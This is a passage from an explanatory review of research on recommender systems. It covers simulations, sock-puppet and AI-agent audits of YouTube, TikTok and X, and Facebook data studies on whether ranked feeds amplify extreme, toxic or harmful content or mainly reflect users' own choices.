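A feedback loop can distort behaviour even if nobody's tastes change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) held tastes fixed and studied only the training loop. They call the problem algorithmic confounding because click records mix what people like with what the system showed them.

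The researchers simulated communities of 100 users over 1,000 intervals, with ten new items in each interval, and repeated every simulation ten times. Users could mostly but not fully predict how much they would enjoy an item, and were more likely to pick items near the top of the list. Four of the six recommenders used common methods, based on: overall popularity, the item's attributes, the behaviour of friends, and patterns across all users. Of the other two, one recommended items at random and the other was an ideal recommender based on users' true tastes. To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user, measured the overlap in what the two consumed, and compared it with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

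When a recommender system was trained only once, simulated users' behaviour became slightly too similar, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the system was repeatedly retrained on behaviour its own recommendations had influenced, every method except random selection made users more alike than their tastes justified. The effect grew with each cycle and did not increase enjoyment. Users who benefited less from the system also tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most with their neighbours'. Repeated retraining may therefore harm people with unusual tastes even when average results look good.

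The confounding also affects the tests that engineers use to choose between algorithms. When they score a new algorithm on old click records, it does better the more it resembles the system that produced those records. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues gave less weight to clicks that the recommender had influenced more, which raised users' enjoyment and reduced the excess similarity. So at least part of the distortion in their simulation came from how the system learned rather than from what its users wanted. The study has no harmful items, and greater similarity could increase or reduce exposure to them, since it would draw people towards a popular falsehood but away from a fringe topic that few others watch.

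### Impulse and reflection

A system can also predict behaviour perfectly and serve people badly. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves, based on their example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps without wanting to. The impulsive self responds to the item on the screen. With probability p, the item appeals to it and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app.

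From these rules one can work out the average session:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those consumed after the reflective self wanted to stop. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| | Wanted items | Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
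|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting feed | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More worthwhile feed | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | 19 | 17 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 11 items to 19. A company that measured only engagement would count them as equal successes, even though one nearly eliminates the user's net benefit and the other nearly doubles it. If the tempting feed becomes slightly more tempting and p reaches 0.92, the net benefit falls to −1.5, and the user would be better off never opening the app. In this model, engagement can rise steadily until the user quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to giving up an addictive product "cold turkey".

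Some tempting posts please both selves, so the paper doesn't conclude that all tempting content is bad. Whether more engagement helps users depends on which posts the platform has available to increase it. The paper's choice to treat the reflective self as the real one is open to objection, because somebody who spends an evening on silly videos and calls it a waste the next morning may have enjoyed the evening. But whichever self's judgement counts, session length is still a poor measure, because the same 19 items could come from two very different evenings.

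### Popularity ranking and political extremes

The models so far are mostly pure theory. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built theirs from measured behaviour and then tested it on people. "Extreme" here describes how far left or right the news outlet is, not whether an article was false or hateful.

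In May and June 2025 the team showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles about a single event, in random order and labelled left, centre or right. Participants clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it. An article was about 1.09 times as likely to be clicked as the one just below it. People preferred articles from their own part of the political spectrum, by a factor of about 1.5 for those at the extremes and 2 for those in the centre. After clicking, about half of those at the extremes said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of everyone else.

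The researchers used these habits in 1,000 simulations of 250 users for each version of a ranking algorithm. The algorithm ordered articles by popularity, with two adjustable settings: how many extra points an article got for a like or share, and how much the ranking was personalised to each political group. Increasing either setting led users to click on more politically extreme articles and widened the gap between what the left and the right clicked on. Personalisation widened the gap more than the extra points did.

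At the highest setting, a click earned one point and a like or share earned another 100. A click by someone who reacts half the time was therefore worth 51 points on average, and a click by someone who reacts 35 per cent of the time was worth 36. People at the political extremes react more often, so their clicks counted about 1.4 times as much as other people's, even though the rule did not take politics into account.

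A second experiment showed 1,534 new participants rankings that changed as people used them. Some rankings counted only clicks and were the same for everyone, while others were fully personalised and included the full bonus for reactions. With the second kind, participants on the left and right clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 per cent less on centrist news. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly. The pattern across topics closely matched the simulations' predictions, with a correlation of 0.88. The rise in extremity was not statistically significant for climate change, and the gap between left and right did not widen for gender policy.

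Both rankings learned from clicks and showed the results to the next person, which created a feedback loop. In the click-only version, the loop moved centrist articles to the top, at an average position of 2.4 out of ten. A different scoring rule, used with the same articles and participants from the same pool, made the loop promote extreme articles instead. This counts against the idea that a feed simply mirrors its audience, because one audience produced two quite different feeds. However, the researchers made the contrast about as large as they could. No platform is known to value a like at 100 clicks, and the experiment never tested the two settings separately. Participants' likes also had no consequences outside the study, and the team measured clicks, not opinions.

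### The amplification paradox

Automated accounts that follow YouTube's recommendations have often ended up with more extreme videos, but browsing records show that few real people reach such videos through recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* presents a model in which both findings are true. The model has 600 users spread across the political spectrum and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The two extreme topics have 75 videos each and appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar viewing histories and offers 20 videos that they watched.

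In the first simulation, users picked at random from whatever the system offered, which is roughly what a simple automated account does. The system recommended more and more extreme videos wherever they began. For users who began with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps. In the second, users picked according to taste. Most ignored the extreme videos, so the recommender learned to offer fewer. The system reduced the consumption of extreme content compared with what users would have chosen for themselves from the whole catalogue.

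The explanation is that people who watch a niche topic closely resemble one another, so a system that matches similar histories tends to lead anyone who doesn't resist its recommendations into the niche. The topic doesn't have to be political, and according to the paper, the same would happen with Japanese carpentry. An audit whose accounts click on anything therefore measures what the system offers a user with no preferences, which doesn't describe any real person.

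The paper compares its model to an existence proof because it shows that one plausible set of assumptions can reconcile the two findings, but not that YouTube works this way. The simulations use only one set of parameter values, and users' tastes never change. Keeping tastes fixed matters a great deal, because if each far-right video made a viewer slightly fonder of the next, as in Dean and Morgenstern's rule, the resistance that protects users in the second simulation could wear away. The result is also an average, and a system can reduce extreme viewing overall while still seriously harming a small group whose tastes make them easy to steer toward extreme videos.

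### X's scoring rule rebuilt

Li and Gao's simulation uses a real formula, the weighted sum with which X scores posts. This formula has a property they call engagement fungibility, which means that a predicted reaction of one kind can always replace a predicted reaction of another at a fixed rate. With the 2023 weights, 27 predicted likes can replace one predicted reply, however few replies the post is likely to get. Li and Gao prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so trying different weights is enough to find out whether such rules can be repaired.

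As an alternative, Li and Gao propose multiplying the usual score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the predicted replies and quotes drop below a threshold. Likes and reposts can then raise a post's ranking only if the post is also likely to draw replies and quotes. They regard replies and quotes as thoughtful reactions, and likes and reposts as instant ones.

The researchers trained a ranking model on 2024 US election posts drawn from a collection of 40 million. They ran 5,000 posts through each scoring rule 100 times, half linking to unreliable sites and half to mainstream news. A post counted as low-credibility if it linked to a site listed as unreliable, so the label describes the source rather than the claim. The gate reduced low-credibility posts' share of exposure, by about 8 per cent at a high threshold. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74.3 per cent shifted exposure towards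 these posts, and only 1 per cent achieved at least half of the gate's effect. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

In the simulation, low-credibility posts got on average only 37 per cent of the exposure of mainstream ones, and on the real platform they got 33 per cent of the views. These results do not prove that X's formula promotes unreliable news over reliable news. Additive scoring favours low-credibility posts only by comparison with the gate. The paper's title is a question about why misinformation spreads faster, but the paper's data do not show unreliable sources reaching more people.

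The gate also does little to filter out misleading posts. When an AI model rated the claims in 400 posts, the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others, and a check against 851 posts that X's users had annotated with Community Notes gave a similar result. The gate also relies on the assumption that writing a reply takes thought. Insults such as "You are a disgrace" are replies too, so the gate might well reduce unreliable links but increase quarrels. Li and Gao never retrain the ranking model inside the simulation, so they measure only the first effect of a new rule, before users, posters and the model have adapted to it.

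### A platform populated by language models

The most elaborate simulations use AI models instead of equations to simulate users. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave 500 simulated users biographies based on respondents to a large American election survey. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated the users' posts and selected what they reposted and whom they followed over 10,000 steps. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers.

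Three familiar faults appeared. About 92 in every 100 follows stayed within the user's own party, an average score of −0.84 on an index of separation where −1 means that nobody follows across party lines. A tenth of users held 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of posts got 90 per cent of all reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1 per cent of the differences in follower numbers, and practically none in one of the five runs.

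Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these faults can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. Their basic platform doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it picked the five posts from strangers by how often others had reposted them, which is a crude form of engagement-based ranking. Their chronological version is a better test because it showed strangers' newest posts instead.

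In that version, the most popular user's following fell from 203 to 56. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Much of the inequality therefore came from the popularity loop. The separation between parties didn't shrink, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. Both problems came from whom the simulated users chose to follow and what they chose to repost. Of five other changes, only a ranking that favoured empathetic and well-reasoned posts clearly weakened the partisan advantage, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.

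A critic of engagement-based ranking could fairly object that these habits may be GPT-4o-mini's rather than people's. A language model given a biography that includes the word "Republican" may produce stereotyped behavior, and follow its own side more consistently than a real Republican, who has other concerns and may have relatives who vote Democrat. Two other language models produced the same overall patterns, but they may reproduce the same stereotype. The researchers say that such simulations are even harder to check against real data than older kinds, and offer their findings as a starting point.

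### Checking a model against a platform

Some of these models have matched real data. D'Ignazi and colleagues predicted the behaviour of people whose data had not been used to build their model, and Li and Gao came close to the actual split of views between reliable and unreliable sources. But a model can match the data without identifying the cause. In the small model, harmful content rises from 5 to 25 per cent of the feed in ten rounds whether the factor of 1.2 comes from the company's weights or from users' preferences.

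Telling these apart requires knowing what people wanted before the feed influenced them. Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation of their work that nobody can observe interests directly. Dean and Morgenstern point out that a platform can only find out how a user feels about an item by showing it, which changes how the user feels. They prove that a platform can still recover the original preferences under certain conditions, but only if people follow the rule in their model. A company could learn more by randomizing a small part of every feed and tracking the same users for months, but outsiders can't do that with Facebook's or TikTok's ranking systems.

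Researchers have begun to use simulations for more modest purposes. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulated users to compare several changes to a feed before anyone tests them on people, because experiments with browser extensions are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access to their data.

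## Audits with automated accounts

Outsiders cannot randomise what TikTok or YouTube shows its users, but they can open accounts and control everything those accounts do. This is the usual way to audit a recommender system, that is, to test it from outside by observing what it shows. A script or an AI model operates most of the accounts. In some smaller studies, people operate them by hand, following written rules. Researchers call both kinds of account sock puppets.

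A typical audit has four steps:

1. Researchers create accounts on clean phones or browsers and choose what the platform can see about them, such as age, language and location.
2. They give each account a history by making it watch, like, search or follow according to a script.
3. They record what the system recommends next and sort it into categories, by hand or with a classifier.
4. They compare the results with those of a control account that differs in one respect, such as its declared age or the videos it has watched.

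Two accounts with identical histories still get somewhat different recommendations, so a careful audit runs several copies of each.

To find amplification, researchers need to compare recommendations with a baseline, such as a chronological feed or the user's own choices. If accounts that watched far-right videos get more far-right recommendations than accounts that watched football, this shows only that the system responds to viewing history, as any personalised system would, including one that reflected its users perfectly. Of the audits below, only one of YouTube and one of X have a suitable baseline.

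### Recommendation paths on YouTube

In the late 2010s, critics feared that YouTube led viewers step by step from mainstream videos to extremist ones. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro and colleagues looked for such paths without using accounts. Between May and July 2019, they collected YouTube's recommendations for 349 channels. Established media ran 68 of them, 84 were part of the alt-right, which promotes racial nationalism, and 112 were part of the "alt-lite", which stops at civic nationalism. The other 85 belonged to the Intellectual Dark Web, a loose circle of contrarian commentators.

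The researchers then simulated a viewer who started at one channel and followed five recommendations at random, with more frequent recommendations more likely to be picked. About 4 per cent of walks that began at an alt-lite channel reached an alt-right channel through YouTube's channel recommendations, compared with about 0.05 per cent through its video recommendations. The video figure is probably too high, because more than three quarters of the video recommendations led outside the 349 channels and the simulated viewer could not follow them.

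Paths to alt-right content existed, but a viewer clicking at random would seldom have reached it through recommended videos. The study used no accounts, so the recommendations were not personalised, and Ribeiro and colleagues warned that personalised recommendations could look completely different.

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 automated accounts viewing histories. Each account watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The accounts were not logged in, so YouTube could recognise them only by their cookies. The researchers estimated each video's slant on a scale from −1 to 1, based on the politicians and other partisan figures followed by people who had shared it on Twitter.

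The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5 per cent of the accounts that had watched only very right-wing videos, compared with 24.1 per cent of the centrist accounts. Amplification is therefore 172 per cent if the baseline is the centrist accounts, but −34.5 per cent if it is what the very-right accounts had already watched. Watch history clearly affected what YouTube recommended, but the recommendations to the very-right accounts were more varied than the videos they had watched.

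Each account then followed the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times, as YouTube's autoplay would. The average slant of the very-right videos that the very-right accounts encountered rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. The share of recommendations from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36.1 per cent of accounts received at least one. Each account collected roughly 80 recommendations, so a share of one or two per cent is enough to produce that last figure. The list of 4,150 problematic channels was also broad, including socialist and religious-conservative channels as well as QAnon and white-identity ones.

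Haroon and colleagues also suspected a right-wing bias, partly because a few dozen accounts that had watched equal amounts of very left-wing and very right-wing content received mostly right-leaning recommendations. But another 2023 study found that YouTube drew users away from extreme right-wing content faster than from extreme left-wing content, according to *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023). So the direction of any political bias in YouTube's system at that time is unsettled.

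### Counterfactual bots

None of this shows what a real viewer with the same history would have watched next. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) designed an audit to find out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They started with browsing records that Nielsen, a market-research company, collected from 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 viewing histories from these records, 32 centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing, and took 120 consecutive videos from each.

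Four logged-in accounts watched the first 60 videos of a history in the same order as the real person, for times in proportion to that person's own. At this point YouTube had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos they behaved differently:

- The control account kept copying the real person.
- The second account always clicked the top video in the sidebar.
- The third clicked a random video from the first 30 in the sidebar.
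- The fourth clicked a random video from the first 15 on the homepage.

The last three are the counterfactual bots. They show what might have happened if the person had suddenly left every choice to YouTube. The researchers gave each channel a partisanship score and calculated

user's part = y(control) − y(rule)

where y is the average score of the videos an account watched in the second half. On this scale zero is the average video, the standard deviation is 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. Suppose a man's next 60 videos average 0.20 and the account that follows the sidebar averages 0.09. The difference of 0.11 is his part, since both accounts gave YouTube the same history and only one of them went on making his choices. If the second account had averaged 0.30, the difference would be negative, and the system would be pushing further right than he went himself.

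The difference was positive under all three rules. In the team's regression, a person with no far-right videos in their first 60 had a difference of 0.016 for random sidebar picks, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. Each far-right video in the first 60 added 0.002 or 0.003, so thirty more increased the difference by roughly one standard deviation. For centrists the difference was small. The accounts that followed recommendations did not drift towards the extremes over the 60 videos, and a further test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

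Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it. This is compatible with Haroon's results, because a right-wing viewer can get more right-wing recommendations than a centrist does and still choose videos further to the right than those recommended.

The design doesn't completely separate the user from the system, because the control accounts replayed what people had watched while YouTube was already recommending videos to them. If someone clicked a far-right video because it appeared in their sidebar, the subtraction counts that click as their preference. Averages can also hide extreme recommendations. A sidebar with 28 mild videos and two extreme ones is moderate on average, but a viewer who always picks the extreme ones will keep finding more. The experiment is good evidence against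 the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers toward extreme videos, but it can't show what the same people would have watched without recommendations.

A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations changed when a user's viewing did. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After about 30 more videos, their sidebars resembled those of someone who had always watched centrist videos. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 did not slow the change in the sidebar, but it slowed the homepage further. On YouTube, then, users could largely undo the effect of their past viewing on recommendations, but only by changing what they watched.

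The experiments took place in early 2023 and used desktop histories, and the accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had already changed its recommendations in 2019, which the company says cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. Earlier claims about radicalisation may have been more accurate for the system before that change. Partisanship is also not the same as harm, and nobody has run this design on TikTok's feed, where the worries are mostly about children.

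### Accounts posing as teenagers and young men

The tests of short-video feeds are smaller, and their results are more dramatic. *Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024) used ten blank phones, five for TikTok and five for YouTube Shorts. On each platform, two accounts represented boys of 16 and 18 with conventional interests such as football and gaming. Two more represented boys who looked for the "manosphere", a network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist communities. The fifth was a control that did not engage with any content.

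The researchers watched more than 29 hours of video. On each phone, they went through eight rounds of 50 recommended videos. Between rounds, they searched for a term that suited the account, such as "gym tips" or "Andrew Tate", and liked the first five results. They counted a video as toxic if it promoted alpha masculinity, misogyny, anti-feminism, reactionary right-wing views or conspiracy theories. They did not count neutral clips by influencers known for such views.

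Every account posing as a boy with particular interests was shown toxic content within 23 minutes. Over the whole test, toxic content made up 34.7 per cent of recommendations on TikTok and 61.5 per cent on YouTube Shorts. By the last round, after two or three hours of viewing, those shares had reached 76 and 78 per cent.

The test's design explains part of this rise. The researchers watched and liked every manosphere, anti-feminist, racist or anti-LGBTQ video that appeared, even on the accounts set up with an interest in football. After a few rounds, the football and Andrew Tate accounts were giving the system similar signals, which may be why the football accounts on TikTok ended up with slightly more toxic content than the manosphere accounts (36.6 per cent against 32.5). The early minutes are better evidence of what the system offers unprompted. TikTok showed manosphere content to the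 account of a 16-year-old with conventional interests in under nine minutes.

The method came from the charity Reset Australia, which in 2022 used ten fake male accounts on YouTube and YouTube Shorts. According to Baker and colleagues, all ten accounts received recommendations for videos hostile to women or feminism, and the Shorts feed reached more extreme material faster than ordinary YouTube. The Shorts feed did not distinguish between underage and adult accounts.

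Kaitlyn Regehr of University College London and colleagues published a similar test of TikTok in 2024. They interviewed young people who engaged with radical content online and used the answers to design archetypes of vulnerable teenage boys, according to the Irish Examiner's *Social media algorithms 'amplifying misogynistic content'*. Each archetype had an account with its own interests, such as loneliness or masculinity. The researchers watched more than 1,000 recommended videos over seven days. The first recommendations matched the accounts' stated interests. After five days, the share of videos with misogynistic content, which included objectification, sexual harassment and discrediting women, had risen from 13 to 56 per cent, according to the Bangladeshi news site Jagonews24. In the previous section's model, this means the odds grew by a factor of about 1.5 a day.

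That result is harder to explain as a reflection of what users do, because a boy who looks for videos about loneliness has not asked for misogyny. But the researchers watched the videos TikTok recommended, and TikTok uses what people watch to choose later recommendations. The longer they stayed on the misogynistic clips, the more of the rise may have come from their own viewing.

Amnesty International's 2023 tests of TikTok had a clearer comparison. Baker and colleagues report that after five or six hours, almost half the videos shown to automated accounts set up to show an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the volume shown to accounts without this interest. Amnesty's researchers also operated accounts by hand, posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, and rewatched the videos about mental health that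 TikTok suggested. Within 3 to 20 minutes, more than half the feed was about mental health struggles. Several videos in a single hour romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide. "Potentially harmful" is a loose category, and some videos about depression help people, but videos that encourage suicide are harmful by any definition.

For five days, the charity Plan International UK tracked what TikTok recommended to fictional boys and girls aged 13 to 16 with interests such as gaming, football, dance and music. The feeds for boys and girls diverged within 20 minutes. Boys got videos glorifying wealth and physical strength alongside misogyny, and girls got videos with unrealistic beauty standards. After an hour of scrolling, some accounts received content about self-harm and suicide.

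Audits have produced conflicting evidence on whether declaring a young age protects children. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) collected over 7,000 videos and found minimal differences between youth and adult accounts. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher and colleagues (2025) found that accounts with a declared age of 13 encountered harmful content significantly more often than those with a declared age of 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

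*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), the largest of the recent TikTok audits, partly contradicts both. Saffari and Pierri ran three accounts for each combination of age (13, 16, 19 and 40) and country (France, Italy and Sweden), and collected 36,971 videos. They used 13 categories of harm from TikTok's rules, from self-harm to gambling. In December 2025 and January 2026, about 23 per cent of the videos shown to accounts that only scrolled were harmful in France, at every age. In Sweden the share rose from 24 per cent at age 13 to 38 per cent at 19, and in Italy from 28 to 49 per cent.

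In April 2026 the same types of account searched for words connected with harm. Between 35 and 56 per cent of the search results were harmful, but when the accounts went back to scrolling, the share of harmful content in their feeds returned to its earlier level. One round of searching did not lead to the escalation seen in Baker's accounts after hours of likes. This may be partly because the script paused for only half a second to a second between scrolls, which gives a platform that relies mainly on viewing time almost no sign of interest in anything.

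The harm rates are uncertain. An AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled a sample of the videos. Its agreement with native speakers was 0.42 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No French age group had an overall rate above 33 per cent before Saffari and Pierri corrected for the model's errors, but the correction raised the rate for 40-year-olds to about 49 per cent. The rates also combine sexually suggestive videos with videos about suicide or hatred. Sexually suggestive videos were the largest category everywhere, and made up half the harmful videos that the Italian 16-year-olds saw.

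*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of TikTok and found that their results reproduced poorly and stayed valid only briefly. The figures from 2023 and 2024 are therefore best read as findings about TikTok in those years.

### AI agents on X

X's chronological feed gives researchers a baseline that the TikTok tests lack. Morosini and colleagues, whose formula for amplification appeared earlier, ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. X had rebuilt its ranking system by the time they published the results in July 2026, so the findings describe the older system.

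OpenAI's GPT-4o operated the accounts. The team wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based typology of American political views, and assigned 80 accounts to each. Every account had eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on the ranked For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. The model read each post's text and chose, based on the persona, whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

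| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 39.2% | 80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 32.3% | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | 14.2% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 23.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

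Toxic posts had the highest ratio of For You to Following posts, but they were uncommon in the Following feed. In every 1,000 posts, the For You feed had about 15 more toxic posts than the Following feed, 45 more polarizing posts and 54 more political posts. The estimated relative increase in toxic posts is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 14 to 70 per cent.

Left-leaning accounts got far more toxic posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but right-leaning accounts did not. If X had simply matched posts to each account's politics, the ranked feed should have shown more right-leaning posts to right-leaning accounts and fewer to left-leaning ones. Instead, it increased them about equally for both groups. This is evidence against the feed simply reflecting what users do, but the agents' behavior may also explain it. Reading replies was one of the few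 things an agent could do, and if it opened the replies under posts its persona disliked, X would have had a reason to show it more of them.

The baseline also has a weakness. Before the test, the agents chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so X partly shaped the Following feed. A bias in the suggestions would distort the comparison in the way Lum and Lazovich's simulation showed.

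The team also changed the age, gender or location that was visible to X while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. These changes had no statistically significant effect on average after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they went in different directions. A change of age or gender may therefore alter the feed for some kinds of user without producing a detectable average effect.

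### Do scripts behave like people?

The main objection to all these audits is that no real person acts like the accounts. Haroon's accounts followed every recommendation, Baker's liked every problematic video, and Saffari and Pierri's barely paused. This can matter because, as the amplification paradox described earlier shows, a system can offer extreme videos to an account with no preferences while real users decline to watch them. Haroon and colleagues accept that their audit shows only what would happen if users followed the recommendations.

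Auditors can reply that they are testing the system, so an account only has to supply a signal, even if it doesn't behave like a person. Morosini and colleagues argue similarly that their AI agents need only behave consistently across accounts and realistically enough to trigger personalisation, and that any quirks of GPT-4o cancel out when they compare two accounts with the same persona. They concede that the quirks could still affect how much amplification they measure, because the agents' likes influence what X shows them.

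The reply is convincing when real people plausibly give the same signal. A depressed 13-year-old may well rewatch videos about depression, so Amnesty's tests are important evidence of what TikTok did with such a child in 2023. The reply is less convincing for an account that likes every anti-feminist video for three hours. Even then, a few accounts can show that something happens. If TikTok recommends videos about suicide to a new account registered to a young teenager, its safeguards have failed in that case, even if the account is atypical.

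Audits cannot say how many people this happens to. The share of users affected is

Σ f(g) × e(g)

added up over every pattern of behaviour g, where f(g) is the share of users who behave that way and e(g) is the chance that the system responds with a harmful feed. An audit estimates e(g) for the few patterns its authors chose. It contains no information about f(g). Suppose that every boy who likes all the misogynistic videos he meets ends up with a mostly toxic feed, as Baker's accounts did. On a platform with ten million boys, that means 10,000 toxic feeds if one boy in 1,000 behaves this way, and 500,000 if one in 20 does. The audit would look exactly the same in both cases.

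Running more automated accounts does not make the results more representative of real users, because the researchers still decide what the accounts do. Haroon and colleagues write that 36.1 per cent of "users" encountered problematic channels, but these users were automated accounts spread across five political categories, including one whose accounts watched only very right-wing videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues classified real viewing histories and found that about 66 per cent were centrist and only 1.1 per cent mostly far right. They could weight their results by these shares because they had started from records of real people.

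## Records of what real users saw and chose

Records of real users show how common each pattern of behaviour is, which audits cannot, and what people chose from the items in front of them. They provide the strongest evidence that feeds reflect their users. The records come from three sources:

- Browsing panels: a research company pays volunteers to install software that logs the pages they visit. A basic log shows what people opened and where they came from, but not what they passed over. Some researchers add a browser extension that saves a copy of each page, including its list of recommended videos or search results.
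- Platform logs: a company's own records show which posts a user could have seen, which ones reached the screen and which ones the user clicked. Outsiders need the company's cooperation to use them.
- Data donation: EU law gives people the right to download the data a platform holds about them, and researchers ask them to pass it on. A TikTok file lists the videos the app played, including those the user swiped away within a second, along with the user's likes and follows.

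*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) gives two reasons for preferring donated data. People describe their own online behaviour unreliably, and automated copying of TikTok's public pages mostly captures popular videos.

### News on Facebook

Facebook's own researchers were the first to try to measure how each step between a news story and its reader narrows the range of politics people see. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) tracked 226,000 links to serious news among 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Between July 2014 and January 2015, these users had 3.8 billion chances to see such a link because a friend had shared it. The links appeared on their screens 903 million times and drew 59 million clicks. The study called a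 link cross-cutting if the people who shared it were mainly on the opposite political side from the user.

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if links came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of links from friends | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction through ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction through users' clicks | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows compare cross-cutting links with like-minded ones. A cross-cutting link shared by a liberal's friend was 8 per cent less likely than a like-minded one to appear on the liberal's screen. If it did appear, the liberal was 6 per cent less likely to click on it.

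Bakshy and colleagues concluded that users' choices limit exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm does. This was true for conservatives, but for liberals the algorithm's ranking had slightly more effect than users' clicks. The largest reduction for liberals, by far, came from who their friends were.

The table may also understate the effect of ranking. People click less on links further down the feed, and the researchers corrected for this when they calculated the users' part. This correction is the right way to measure taste, but if Facebook placed cross-cutting links lower in the feed, neither row includes the clicks they lost because of their position.

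*Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), by the same researchers, reports that only a quarter of active American adults on Facebook gave an identifiable ideology. These people used the site more than others and were more often men. The study also did not measure harm, since whether an article matches a reader's ideology does not determine its accuracy or quality.

A later study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. It compared all the political news users could have seen with what they saw and what they reacted to. Liberal and conservative audiences were highly segregated in the news they could have seen, more segregated in what they saw, and most segregated in what they reacted to. A substantial share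 of the news had only conservative readers, with no liberal equivalent of that size. Lazer said in *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* (Northeastern Global News) that Facebook pages and groups contributed more to the segregation than friends' posts did, and that far more of the content labelled as misinformation had conservative audiences than liberal ones.

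Segregation was higher in what the feed showed users than in what their friends, pages and groups posted. A fair sample of those posts would not have raised segregation, so by that baseline the feed amplified like-minded news. Part of the increase may reflect users' earlier reactions, since Facebook's ranking learns from clicks. The pool of available posts doesn't purely reflect users' choices either, because they may have joined some of those pages and groups after Facebook suggested them.

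The measured segregation also depends on whether researchers score whole websites or individual articles. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a critique by a co-author of the 2015 study, argues that scoring whole websites understates how far the two sides' reading differs. A newspaper can look neutral on average even if conservatives share one half of its articles and liberals the other. In the evidence from 2020, the critique finds no meaningful "filter bubble", a feed from which the algorithm has removed opposing views.

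### How viewers reach extreme channels on YouTube

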